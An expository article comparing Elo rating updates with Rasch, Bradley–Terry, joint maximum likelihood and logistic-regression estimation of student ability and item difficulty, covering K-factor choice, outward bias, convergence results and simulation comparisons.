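# Elo ratings compared with Rasch and logistic models for estimating item difficulty and ability

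## The Elo update, the Rasch model and logistic regression

The Elo rating system estimates players' strength from the results of their games. Each player has a numerical rating, and the gap between two players' ratings determines the expected result when they meet. After the game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by a lot after an upset and by a little otherwise. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, introduced the system for the United States Chess Federation in 1960, and it has since spread to online games and to sports such as football.

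The same method can rate students and test questions. It treats each answer as a match, which the student wins if the answer is correct and the question wins if it is wrong. The student's rating estimates ability (θ), and the rating of the question, which test developers call an item, estimates difficulty (d). Brinkhuis and Maris (2009), in *Dynamic Parameter Estimation in Student Monitoring Systems*, proposed this use at Cito, the Dutch national institute for test development, to follow students' progress. In 2011, Klinkenberg and colleagues used a version in Math Garden, an online system for arithmetic practice. Pelanek (2016) surveyed work of this kind in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, and *Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) describes Elo as widely used in large-scale online education.

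Psychometrics, the field that measures abilities with tests, already had a model of a person answering an item, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Elo and the Rasch model use the same formula for the chance of a correct answer, but they estimate θ and d differently. The usual Rasch methods fit all the answers together, while Elo updates the person's θ and the item's d after each answer and then doesn't use that answer again.

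### The Rasch formula

Under the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers an item of difficulty d correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

which is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal, p is 0.5. A person one unit above the item has a 73% chance, two units above it 88%, and one unit below it 27%. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, because the formula rearranges to

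ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d

A student who is one logit stronger than another therefore has 2.72 times the other's odds of success on every item, since d cancels when one odds is divided by the other. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. Robitzsch (2021) points out in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model* that any fit has to fix the zero by convention, for instance by setting the average ability to zero. Ratings can therefore be compared by their differences but not by their ratios.

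The Rasch model is the simplest logistic model in item response theory (IRT), a family of models that link the chance of a correct answer to properties of the person and the item. More complex IRT models add parameters such as a discrimination for each item, which makes its curve steeper or flatter. Because the Rasch model leaves these out, the number of items a person got right contains all the information the answers give about that person's ability, regardless of which items they were. Stanford's *Models*, a chapter of the 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science* by Truong and Koyejo, proves that among models in which the chance of success depends on θ − d alone, only the logistic curve has this property.

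### One Elo update

Elo begins with a guess, usually 0 for every student and every item. When a student answers an item, the current ratings go into the Rasch formula to give the expected result p. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Elo update is

θ ← θ + K × (r − p)

d ← d + K × (p − r)

The K-factor, K, sets how far one result moves a rating. Elo's chess formula has the same form. The new rating equals the old rating plus K × (actual score − expected score), and a draw counts as one half.

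Suppose a student rated 0 answers an item rated 0.5, with K at 0.4. The expected result is 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.378. If the answer is correct, the student's rating rises by 0.4 × (1 − 0.378) = 0.249, and the item's falls by the same amount to 0.251. The formula now gives this student about a 50% chance on this item. If the answer is wrong, the student's rating falls by only 0.4 × 0.378 = 0.151, and the item's rises to 0.651.

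The rule works because the steps are unequal. If the ratings are right, the student gains 0.249 in 37.8% of cases and loses 0.151 in the other 62.2%, so the expected gain and loss cancel at 0.094 each. If the student is stronger than the rating implies, correct answers come more often than expected and the rating tends to climb.

Pelanek notes that Elo and the Rasch model have the same functional form but differ in their estimation procedure. IRT ordinarily uses maximum likelihood, while Elo uses what he calls heuristic equations. They also differ in purpose, since basic IRT models treat ability as constant, which is reasonable for the length of a test, whereas Elo can track an ability that changes.

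The expected result can also be adjusted for guessing. For a multiple-choice item with k options, Pelanek replaces p with 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × p and leaves the update unchanged. With four options, the student in the example would have a 53% chance of answering correctly instead of 38%, and a correct answer would raise the rating by 0.187 instead of 0.249, because the student may have guessed.

### Chess points and logits

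Chess ratings look different because Elo chose numbers that fitted an older rating system. The chess formula is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R1 − R2)/400))

where R1 and R2 are the two ratings. Since 10 equals e^2.303, this is the Rasch formula with the difference in ratings divided by 400 / ln 10 = 173.7. One logit is therefore about 174 chess points. FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, calls its scale arbitrary in its rating regulations and sets the interval between classes of player at 200 points, which is 1.15 logits and gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76.

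K converts in the same way, and K values are comparable only on the same scale. A chess K of 32 is 32 / 173.7 = 0.18 logits, while the K of 0.4 in the example is about 69 chess points, more than twice as much. An older FIDE handbook, quoted in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes K as "a stabilising influence" and estimates that a rating turns over in about 75 games at a K of 10, 50 games at 15 and 30 games at 25. Those three K values are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14 logits.

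### The Bradley–Terry model

Elo's formula for two players also has an ancestor in statistics. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired contests in 1952 in which each contestant has a positive strength π, and contestant 1 beats contestant 2 with probability

π1 / (π1 + π2)

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that player 1 beats player 2 as π1 / (π1 + π2), where π is a player's strength. Writing each strength as π = e^θ and dividing top and bottom by e^θ1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ1 − θ2))), the logistic function again. The Bradley–Terry model is thus the Rasch model with a second player in place of the item. In practice, chess players come from one population and each plays many others from it, while students are compared directly only with items. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The two curves have nearly the same shape,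 and most current versions of Elo use the logistic because it is easier to compute.

### Fitting the whole table at once

The usual alternative to updating is to collect all the answers first. Joint maximum likelihood (JML) looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the full table of right and wrong answers as probable as possible. With these values, every person's expected number of correct answers under the model equals the number they actually got right, and the same is true of every item. No formula gives all the values at once, so the software alternates between abilities and difficulties. It starts with every difficulty at zero, finds each person's best-fitting ability, and shifts the abilities so that their average is zero. It then holds the abilities fixed while it finds the best-fitting difficulties, and repeats the process until the values stop changing.

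Briggs, in *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a course chapter written with the AI tool Claude Code, runs this procedure on 1,000 people's answers to five items from the Law School Admission Test. The largest change in any item's difficulty was 2.39 logits in the first cycle, 0.10 in the second and below 0.001 by the fifth, when the procedure stopped. The easiest item, which 92% of people got right, ended at a difficulty of −2.48, and the hardest, which 55% got right, at 0.62.

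One step in the JML cycle closely resembles the Elo update. To correct a person's ability estimate, the software sums r − p over all of that person's answers and divides by the sum of p(1 − p), the information in those answers. Elo uses the same r − p, one answer at a time, but multiplies it by K instead of dividing by the information. JML also revisits old answers with better estimates of everything else, which ordinary Elo never does.

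JML has two defects that matter whenever it is used as the benchmark for Elo. A person who got everything right has no finite ability estimate, since a higher ability always fits better. This was true of 298 of the 1,000 people in Briggs's data, and he assigned them a placeholder value of 4. JML also spreads the difficulties too widely, by a factor of about n/(n − 1) for a test of n items, which is 25% too wide with five items and about 3% with thirty. Adding people does not fix this, because each one adds another ability to estimate. The usual remedy is to multiply the difficulties by (n − 1)/n afterwards, which changes the easiest of the five items from −2.48 to −1.99. Because the error stretches all the difficulties by about the same factor, it barely changes their order, and comparing estimates by correlation will not reveal it.

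Two other Rasch methods estimate item difficulties without estimating each person's ability. Marginal maximum likelihood treats ability as a draw from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it. Conditional maximum likelihood compares only people with the same total score, among whom the pattern of right and wrong answers depends on the difficulties but not on ability. For example, if a person got exactly one of two items right, the chance that it was item 1 is e^(−d1) / (e^(−d1) + e^(−d2)), which does not depend on the person's ability θ. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the two items as the contestants.

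### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, leads to the same place. It models the log-odds of a "yes" as a constant plus a weighted sum of inputs. For a table of answers, give each student an input that equals 1 on that student's own answers and 0 everywhere else, and do the same for each item. With two students and three items, the second student's answer to the third item becomes the row 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. All the other weights drop out, which leaves

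ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + (weight of the student) + (weight of the item)

where μ is the constant. Vie and Kashima (2018), in *Knowledge Tracing Machines*, show the identity in a line: let the student's weight be θ − μ and the item's weight −d, and the right-hand side is θ − d. This is the Rasch model, and fitting the regression by maximum likelihood is JML under another name, infinite abilities included. Kandemir, Vie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation of the Multi-Concept Multivariate Elo Rating System to Medical Students' Training*, built their regression in this way so that it would match their Elo model of French medical students, with a separate ability for each student in each of 31 specialties.

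The penalty, however, often does differ. A penalised regression discourages large weights by adding a term to the quantity it minimises, commonly λ times the sum of the squared weights. Robitzsch notes that such a ridge penalty on abilities is equivalent to a normal prior distribution, that is, to the belief before seeing any answers that most abilities lie near zero. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, most strongly for people with few answers, and keeps the estimates for perfect scorers finite. For example, if a student has answered five items of difficulty 0, all correctly, the estimate without a penalty is infinite. With the penalty that corresponds to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.18, and after fifty correct answers out of fifty it is 2.82. Elo with K at 0.4 and the items held at 0 would put the student at 0.82 after the first five. Its starting value of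 0 therefore works rather like a prior, although nobody chose it as one. For students with few answers, the estimates from two logistic regressions with different penalties can differ as much from each other as either does from Elo's.

### Proportion correct

The crudest estimate of an item's difficulty is its proportion correct, the share of answers to it that are right, which requires no model. One can compute proportion correct for a person in the same way. If everybody has answered every item, an item's proportion correct contains all the information in the data about its difficulty under the Rasch model, and joint maximum likelihood (JML) puts the items in the same order as proportion correct does.

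Proportion correct is a misleading measure of difficulty when different people answer different items, and online platforms seldom give everyone the same items. Students of ability 1 will get an item of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time, and students of ability −1 only 27% of the time. Elo and the Rasch methods correct for this because the predicted probability p depends on the student's ability.

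### Why update after every answer, and by how much

Brinkhuis and Maris had in mind schools that want to notice quickly when a student falls behind, without imposing long tests. Updating the estimate after each answer suits these schools better than waiting until the end of a test. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) also defends updating after each answer, because answering an item may itself teach the student something, although several answers from one sitting could reasonably count as evidence of one fixed ability.

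Elo also needs less computation than a joint fit. Once the difficulties are known, estimating one student's ability by maximum likelihood is quick, but refitting the difficulties along with everything else takes much more work. In the six months that Kandemir and colleagues studied, 8,616 students made 26.8 million attempts at 357,317 questions, and a joint fit would have to process all of those attempts. A basic Elo update changes only the student's ability and the item's difficulty. A new item can also enter an Elo system with a difficulty of 0 and get its rating from the answers that follow, with no separate trial beforehand.

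If K is too small, a rating takes so long to get near the true value that a student may leave the platform first. With a large K, the last few answers dominate and the rating fluctuates widely. According to Pelanek, earlier studies of students used a constant K of 0.4. With any constant K, the rating keeps moving around the true value however many answers come in. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size.

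Most educational versions therefore replace K with an uncertainty function, which shrinks as answers accumulate. The usual one is

U(n) = a / (1 + b × n)

where n is the number of earlier answers by that student or to that item, a is the size of the first step and b sets how fast the steps shrink. Pelanek's geography system used a = 1 and b = 0.05. Kandemir and colleagues used a = 1 and b = 0.5, with a floor of 0.03 for students only.

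| Earlier answers | Constant K | Pelanek | Kandemir and colleagues, items | Kandemir and colleagues, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Both teams found that many choices of a and b gave nearly the same results. The floor matters more, and it reflects a difference between students and items that has no equivalent in chess. Teaching is supposed to change students, so their K has to stay large enough for the rating to keep up. An item's difficulty mostly stays the same, though Pelanek gives the location of Guinea as an exception, since more people may have known it while the Ebola epidemic was in the news. Items on a busy platform also collect far more answers than any one student gives, so their updates can become very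 small without leaving their ratings stuck at a wrong value.

*A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems* (2019) notes that the update is zero-sum when both sides use the same K, meaning the item loses whatever the student gains. This no longer holds when the student and item have separate uncertainty functions. For example, with Pelanek's values of a and b, if a new student rated 0 correctly answers an item rated 0.5 that already has 1,000 answers, the student's rating rises by 0.62 and the item's falls by 0.01.

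## What the mathematics says about Elo as an estimator

The Elo update looks like a rule of thumb, but the quantity r − p in it is the slope of the Rasch likelihood. When a student of ability θ answers an item of difficulty d, the log-likelihood of the answer r is

r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)

which is ln p after a correct answer and ln(1 − p) after a wrong one. Since p itself rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), a small increase in θ changes the log-likelihood at the rate

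r × (1 − p) − (1 − r) × p = r − p

and a small increase in d changes it at the rate p − r. These are the brackets in the Elo update. Elo thus moves each rating uphill on the likelihood of the latest answer, by K times the slope. Statisticians call this procedure stochastic gradient ascent, because it follows the slope for one randomly arriving answer instead of the sum of the slopes for all of them. The log-likelihood bends downward everywhere, with a second derivative of −p(1 − p), so it has no false peaks where the climb could get stuck.

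An Elo update is exactly a step up the slope of the likelihood only for the logistic function, as Szczecinski (2026) proves in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*. Arpad Elo's 1978 book used the normal curve, for which the slope contains another factor, equal to 1.6 for an even match and 2.4 when one side is two units stronger. Elo's original rule left this factor out, so it only approximated the slope. Szczecinski considers the difference unimportant in practice because taking one step per answer is already an approximation.

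### The order of the answers

Elo updates once after each answer and never revisits earlier ones, so its result depends on the order of the answers. Suppose K is 0.4, the item's difficulty is fixed at 0 and the student starts at 0. A correct answer raises the student to 0.2, where the expected result is 0.55. A wrong answer then lowers the rating by 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, and the student ends at −0.02. If the wrong answer comes first, the student ends at +0.02. Maximum likelihood gives 0 in both cases, because its estimate depends only on the number of correct answers.

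Long runs make the effect much larger. Ten correct answers followed by ten wrong ones leave the student at −0.83, and the reverse order ends at +0.83, while maximum likelihood still gives 0. If the student's ability was constant, this 1.65-logit difference is an error. If the student forgot something halfway through, −0.83 is the better estimate because the last ten answers are better evidence of present ability. Each new answer multiplies the influence of the older ones by about 1 − Kw, where w is the information in an answer, p(1 − p). With K at 0.4 and evenly matched items, this factor is 0.9, and an answer loses half its influence within seven more answers.

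### How far a rating wanders when K is constant

A few assumptions make it possible to calculate how precise a rating is. Suppose the Rasch model holds, the student's ability does not change, the item difficulties are known, and every answer carries the same information w. Let e be the error, meaning the rating minus the true ability. When e is small, the expected result is too high by about w × e, so one update changes the error to

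new e = (1 − Kw) × e + K × noise

The noise is the difference between the answer, scored 0 or 1, and p, the true probability that it is correct. The variance of the noise is p(1 − p), which is w again.

Two results follow from this equation. The average error shrinks by the factor 1 − Kw with each answer, so a rating closes 63% of any gap in about 1/(Kw) answers. The noise meanwhile keeps pushing the rating about, and the variance V of the error settles where one update leaves it unchanged. That happens when V = (1 − Kw)²V + K²w, which gives

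V = K / (2 − Kw)

With K at 0.3 and items that the student gets right 70% of the time, w is 0.21. The rating's variance is 0.155, a standard deviation of 0.39 logits, and the settling time is 16 answers. For an item on which the student's true chance is 70%, the rating usually corresponds to a chance between 61% and 78%. A maximum likelihood estimate from n answers has a variance of about 1/(nw), so the rating is about as precise as a maximum likelihood estimate from 31 answers, even if the student has given thousands.

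| K | Standard deviation of the error, in logits | Answers needed to close 63% of a gap | Answers that give maximum likelihood the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 159 | 316 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 48 | 94 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 12 | 23 |

w is 0.21 in all four rows. The first row is the floor that Kandemir and colleagues set for their medical students. It gives steady ratings, but if a student's ability in one specialty jumped by one logit, the rating would take about 159 answers in that specialty to rise by 0.63 logits.

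The calculation above assumes that opponents' ratings are known. Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues (2022) analysed round-robin tournaments, in which opponents' ratings also change, and checked their theory against results from the Italian volleyball league. In logits, their formulas give a variance of about K/2 and a settling time of 4/K matches, which agree with the formulas above when w is 0.25 and Kw is small. Szczecinski tested them by simulating 30 players 200 times. At an average K of 20 chess points (0.11 logits), the predicted variance was 1,740 squared points and the simulated variance was 1,762. At a K of 60 (0.34 logits), they were 5,220 and 5,807. The approximation is therefore good at small K but 10% too low at a K typical of educational systems. Omitting the term Kw explains less than half of that shortfall.

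The rule of thumb in that work is that ratings have converged after two or three settling times, or 32 to 48 answers at a K of 0.3. Szczecinski applied the same ideas to six years of the FIFA men's football ranking and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged. He also proposes that two ratings should differ by at least √K logits, or 0.55 at a K of 0.3, for about 84% confidence that the higher-rated player is better. Neighbouring players in the top 20 of FIDE's March 2026 list were less than 20 chess points (0.12 logits) apart, which is too close to rank them with confidence.

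The equations above show why no constant K is best for every number of games or answers. For a student who starts one logit from the true ability, the mean squared error after 20 answers is about 0.46 with K at 0.1 and 0.22 with K at 0.3. After 100 answers, it is 0.06 with K at 0.1 and 0.16 with K at 0.3. Chan (2022), in *MSE-optimal K-factor of the Elo rating system for round-robin tournament*, derived the K that minimises the mean squared error in a round-robin tournament.

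### The outward bias

A constant K also makes the average rating slightly wrong. Once a rating has settled, its average change must be zero, so the average expected result has to equal the true chance of a correct answer. The logistic curve flattens as it rises above 50%. If a rating fluctuates around the true ability of a student who usually succeeds, the low excursions therefore reduce p by more than the high ones increase it, and the average p comes out too low. To restore the balance, the average rating has to sit above the true ability. Expanding p to second order around the truth turns this condition into

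w × (average error) + ½ × w × (1 − 2p) × V = 0

and therefore

average error ≈ ½ × (2p − 1) × V

Ratings are too high on average for students who answer most items correctly and too low for students who answer most incorrectly, and this bias disappears at p = 0.5. With K = 0.3, the bias is 0.03 logits for a student who gets 70% right and 0.06 for one who gets 90% right, which is small compared with fluctuations of 0.39. Systems that estimate item difficulties at the same time can have larger errors, which simulations have measured.

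Brinkhuis and Maris identified the problem in 2009 by working out two updates for a player whose rating starts at their true ability. The average rating still equals the true ability after one update but not after two, unless K is zero. They then considered a system that always picks an item whose difficulty equals the current rating. Every update then moves the rating up or down by K/2, and each sequence of answers is as likely as the same sequence with right and wrong swapped, so the average rating stays at the true ability. This agrees with the formula, but such a system needs an unlimited supply of items with known difficulties.

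Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, simulated two players and found the same outward bias. To make it visible they used a K of 1, which equals 2 logits here because they score a loss as −1 instead of 0. They describe the exact size of the bias as unknown and cite numerical work suggesting that the average rating might not depend on K. The average must depend on K in general, because they also prove that the ratings converge on the true strengths as K shrinks, and the bias is roughly proportional to K by the formula above.

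Fluctuation in the ratings also makes individual predictions too confident, even though they are right on average. Part of any large rating gap is noise, so the true gap is usually smaller. In Szczecinski's simulation, predictions fitted best when the rating gaps were divided by 1.13 at a K of 20 chess points and by 1.45 at a K of 60. At the larger K, this correction reduced the log loss, the average negative log-likelihood of the results, from 0.62 to 0.60.

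### How fast K should shrink

With constant K, the variance never falls below K/(2 − Kw). An uncertainty function, a/(1 + bn), removes this limit if it shrinks at the right speed. After n answers, the total information is nw, and one more answer moves the maximum likelihood estimate by about (r − p)/(nw). The ideal K is therefore 1/(nw). Since a/(1 + bn) equals (a/b)/(n + 1/b), it approaches (a/b)/n after many answers, and the efficient choice is

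a/b = 1/w

This is 4 if every item is an even match and 5 if w is 0.2.

The parameters a and b also have a Bayesian interpretation. If abilities follow a normal distribution with variance s² and each answer provides information w, the best K after n answers is approximately s²/(1 + s²wn). So a corresponds to s², and b/a to w. Pelanek's values of a = 1 and b = 0.05 imply information of 0.05 per answer, a quarter or less of what a well-matched item provides. Kandemir and colleagues' values of a = 1 and b = 0.5 imply 0.5 per answer, twice the maximum possible under the Rasch model.

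The cost of a wrong ratio follows from putting a variance proportional to 1/n into the same error equation. With c = a/b, the variance in the long run is

(cw)² / (2cw − 1)

times that of maximum likelihood. The expression equals 1 when cw is 1 and grows without limit as cw falls towards ½. Below a/b = 1/(2w), which is 2 for evenly matched items and 2.5 when w is 0.2, the steps shrink too quickly to undo the early errors. The squared error then falls more slowly than 1/n, in proportion to 1/n^(2cw).

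| a/b | Information per answer that it implies | Variance relative to maximum likelihood, w = 0.21 | Variance relative to maximum likelihood, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kandemir and colleagues) | 0.5 | keeps growing | keeps growing |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 20 (Pelanek) | 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

A ratio that is too large increases the variance much less than one that is too small. A ratio three times the ideal gives 1.8 times the variance at the ideal, and so does a ratio only 40% below it. Pelanek's ratio of 20 wastes more than half of the information if ability and difficulty stay constant, but it lets ratings follow students who are learning. Very easy items also need a larger ratio. If students get 90% right, w is 0.09, the ideal ratio is 11, and even a ratio of 5 is below the threshold.

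The ratio of 2 matters most for items, because Kandemir and colleagues set no floor on K for them. An item that 90% of students of ability 0 answer correctly has a true difficulty of −2.2. If its estimate starts at 0, iterating the average update with their a and b brings it to about −1.6 after 100 answers, −1.8 after 1,000 and about −2 after 10,000. Their questions averaged 75 attempts each. With Pelanek's values, the estimate is within about 0.1 of the true difficulty after 100 answers. A ratio that is too small therefore compresses difficulties towards the starting value, especially for rarely answered items, which can put items in the wrong order.

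Both teams nevertheless saw little difference between settings, probably because they judged the settings by how well they predicted answers, which errors of this size barely affect. Rating the item at −1.8 instead of −2.2 changes the predicted probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.86. This raises the average log loss by 0.008 from 0.325, the loss when the predicted probability is exactly right. A setting can therefore predict almost as well as any other and still give difficulties that are noticeably wrong.

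### The faults of joint maximum likelihood

The curvature that biases Elo also explains why joint maximum likelihood (JML) stretches difficulties by a factor of about L/(L − 1) on a test of L items. An ability estimated from L evenly matched items has a variance of about 4/L. Near p = 0.5, the formula for the outward bias gives a proportional stretch of a quarter of that variance, or 1/L. For 30 items this is 3.3%, close to the 3.4% that L/(L − 1) gives. Likewise, an Elo system in which students' ratings have a variance of 0.155 would stretch its items' difficulties by about 4%. More answers per student reduce the stretch in JML, but in Elo with a constant K only a smaller K does.

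JML has no finite ability estimate for a student who makes no mistakes, while the student's Elo rating keeps rising, but more and more slowly. After fifty straight correct answers on items held at 0, Elo with a K of 0.4 rates the student at about 2.9, close to the 2.82 from a logistic regression with a standard normal prior.

In 2021, Robitzsch compared 32 variants of Rasch estimation to measure how much such choices matter. He simulated 250, 500 or 1,000 people answering 10 or 30 items, with difficulties spaced evenly or unevenly from −1.5 to 1.5 or from −3 to 3 logits. Abilities followed one of eight distributions, including normal, skewed and U-shaped ones. He generated 1,000 data sets for each of the 192 conditions. Everyone answered every item, the responses always followed the Rasch model, and Elo was not among the methods. The table shows the results for 1,000 people with normally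 distributed abilities and evenly spaced difficulties between −3 and 3. Bias is the average absolute bias of the difficulty estimates in logits, and the error column gives the root mean square error with the best method set to 100.

| Method | Bias, 10 items | Error, 10 items | Bias, 30 items | Error, 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 0.004 | 103 | 0.003 | 101 |
| Marginal maximum likelihood, normal abilities | 0.004 | 102 | 0.003 | 101 |
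| JML, extreme scorers removed | 0.083 | 145 | 0.024 | 106 |
| Penalised JML, prior standard deviation 1 | 0.106 | 154 | 0.052 | 115 |
| Penalised JML, prior standard deviation 1.5 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.007 | 101 |
| Penalised JML, prior standard deviation 2 | 0.075 | 136 | 0.035 | 111 |

The JML version in the table drops people with perfect or zero scores and then multiplies the difficulties by (L − 1)/L. With 10 items, the uncorrected stretch would average about 0.19 logits, so the correction seems to remove a little over half of it. Among the penalised versions in the table, a prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 did best and one with a standard deviation of 1 did worst, even though the simulated abilities had a standard deviation of 1.

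Conditional maximum likelihood kept the bias below 0.025, Robitzsch's limit for acceptable performance, in all 192 conditions, while JML without extreme scorers did so in 54%. Marginal maximum likelihood that assumes normally distributed abilities did so in 81%, because it performs poorly when the true distribution is far from normal. A modified JML that adjusts each person's score slightly away from the extremes had the lowest overall error, but its bias was acceptable in only 56% of conditions.

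The methods differed only modestly with 30 items, so comparing Elo with JML on long tests is nearly the same as comparing it with Rasch estimation in general. On short tests, Elo could disagree with JML and still be closer to the true values.

### What mathematicians have proved about convergence

For a constant K, the proofs concern the stationary distribution, which is the stable spread of values within which a rating keeps fluctuating. Cortez and Tossounian trace the first results to Avdeev, who studied a player with one opponent in 2014 and 2015, and to Aldous, who proved in 2017 that the ratings of any number of players approach a unique stationary distribution. In 2015, Pierre-Emmanuel Jabin and Stéphane Junca approximated the players with a continuous distribution, which suits a very large league with a very small K. *An Elo-type rating model for players and teams of variable strength*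 (2021) credits them with showing that ratings in this version converge to the players' true strengths.

Cortez and Tossounian keep both the number of players and K finite. They prove that the ratings approach their stationary distribution exponentially fast, and that for small K the average distance from the true strengths is at most proportional to √K. This agrees with the approximate variance of K/2, which gives a typical error of √(K/2). Their simulations suggest that the error is proportional to √K when K is small and roughly proportional to K when K is larger.

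The error bounds in these theorems are much larger than the errors that occur in practice. If the strongest and weakest players are one logit from the average, the explicit bound applies only up to a K of 0.09, where it guarantees an average error below 2 logits. The approximation K/2 implies an average error of 0.17 logits at that K. The theorem therefore shows how the error changes with K, but estimating its size requires the approximate formulas or a simulation.

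*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* proves a stronger result for ratings averaged over time: after an initial period, the average of a player's successive ratings approaches the true strength about as fast as the best known guarantees for maximum likelihood fitted to all the results at once, apart from logarithmic factors. Averaging reduces the random fluctuation but not the bias, so K must also shrink as the number of matches grows. The proof requires a K below 0.25, less than the 0.4 common in early studies of students. It also assumes that ratings are capped, which is rare in real systems, although in the paper's experiments the ratings stayed bounded without a cap when K was small.

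The speed in this theorem depends on who plays whom, through the spectral gap, which measures how quickly information about one pair of players spreads to all the others. If two groups never meet, the gap is zero, and no method can place them on one scale. Similarly, *Boltzmann and Fokker-Planck equations modelling the Elo rating system with learning effects* (2018) concludes that ratings in the continuous version may fail to converge to the true strengths if people play only opponents with similar ratings.

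Brinkhuis and Maris showed that matching students closely to items removes the outward bias when the item difficulties are known. But when Elo also has to estimate the difficulties, very close matching leaves weak students and hard items with few links to the rest of the scale.

Sources differ on how much remains open. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) describes it as unknown whether Elo has a limiting distribution, since from a given start the ratings can reach only a countable set of values and may never return to any of them. Theorems by Aldous and by Cortez and Tossounian answer this question when each player has one fixed strength. The stationary distribution can be spread over a continuum even if no exact set of ratings ever recurs. Those theorems do not apply to results that no single strength can explain, such as when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C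 usually beats A.

These results also do not cover students who learn. Cortez and Tossounian list changing strengths among the open problems for a finite league with a fixed K. Researchers have studied learning mainly in the continuous version, where strengths and ratings rise together as people keep playing.

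## Simulations that compare Elo with Rasch estimation

The formulas for Elo's errors assume that item difficulties are known or that K is small, and neither is true of a new learning platform. A simulation can avoid these assumptions. The researcher chooses abilities and difficulties, generates answers from them with a model such as Rasch's, runs Elo and a conventional fit on the same answers, and compares both sets of estimates with the chosen values. Real data do not allow this check because the true abilities are unknown, and two methods that agree may both be wrong.

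### Correlation and RMSE

Most of these simulations score a method by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. A correlation of 1 means only that the estimates plotted against the true values fall on a straight line, which can have any upward slope. A rank correlation is less strict because it compares only the order of the values. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures how far the estimates are from the true values in logits, so it includes error from a stretched scale.

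This difference matters to a platform that picks items by predicted success. Suppose its ratings put every ability and difficulty at 1.5 times its true value, so that they still correlate perfectly with the true values. To give a student a 75% chance of success, the platform chooses an item rated 1.10 logits below the student, but the true gap is 0.73 logits and the student's true chance is 68%.

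A correlation also depends on how much people differ. Estimates with a typical error of 0.4 logits correlate 0.93 with the truth if the abilities have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.98 if it is 2 and 0.78 if it is 0.5. Pelanek and Morrison (2019), in *Comparing Elo, Glicko, IRT, and Bayesian IRT Statistical Models*, both drew abilities and difficulties from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so their correlations are comparable. In such a population, an answer to a randomly chosen item carries 0.18 units of information on average, and the best correlation that any method can reach after n answers is about

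√(0.18n / (1 + 0.18n))

The highest possible correlation is 0.69 after 5 answers, 0.80 after 10, 0.85 after 15 and 0.92 after 30. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore about as good as possible on a 15-item test but poor on a 30-item test.

### Random and adaptive selection of items

Pelanek (2016) used the Rasch model to simulate students who each answered between 10 and 100 of 150 items. He estimated the item difficulties with Elo, JML and proportion correct, and calculated the rank correlation between each set of estimates and the true difficulties. In one version students received random items, and in another they received the items closest in difficulty to their ability. He also mixed the two kinds of selection in different proportions for a group of 200 students.

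With random selection, all three methods gave very similar results, and even proportion correct ordered the items well. With adaptive selection, proportion correct gave poor estimates, and adding students did not improve them. This is because adaptive selection gives students items they have about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Strong students get the hard items and weak students the easy ones, so about half the answers to both kinds of item are correct. Elo's difficulty estimates stayed nearly the same as JML's. Pelanek found the same pattern for abilities.

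He also reports that, once the difficulties are well estimated, ten answers from a new student give an ability estimate that correlates 0.8 with true ability. The formula above gives a maximum correlation of 0.80 for ten random items and 0.85 for ten perfectly matched ones, so Elo used nearly all the information in the ten answers.

This comparison somewhat favored Elo, because Pelanek chose the two constants in its uncertainty function, 4/(1 + 0.5n), by a grid search on the simulated data. With these constants, a first answer to an evenly matched item moves a rating by 2 logits. The ratio a/b is 8, which gives 20% to 33% more variance than maximum likelihood by the formula for shrinking K. Pelanek found that other settings performed similarly, but a new platform has no true difficulties to tune against. When he tuned the constants for his geography system on real answers, he got a ratio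 of 20, which is less efficient when abilities are constant.

JML also had an advantage, as Pelanek points out, because the simulation assumed no learning, whereas real students' abilities usually vary at least a little.

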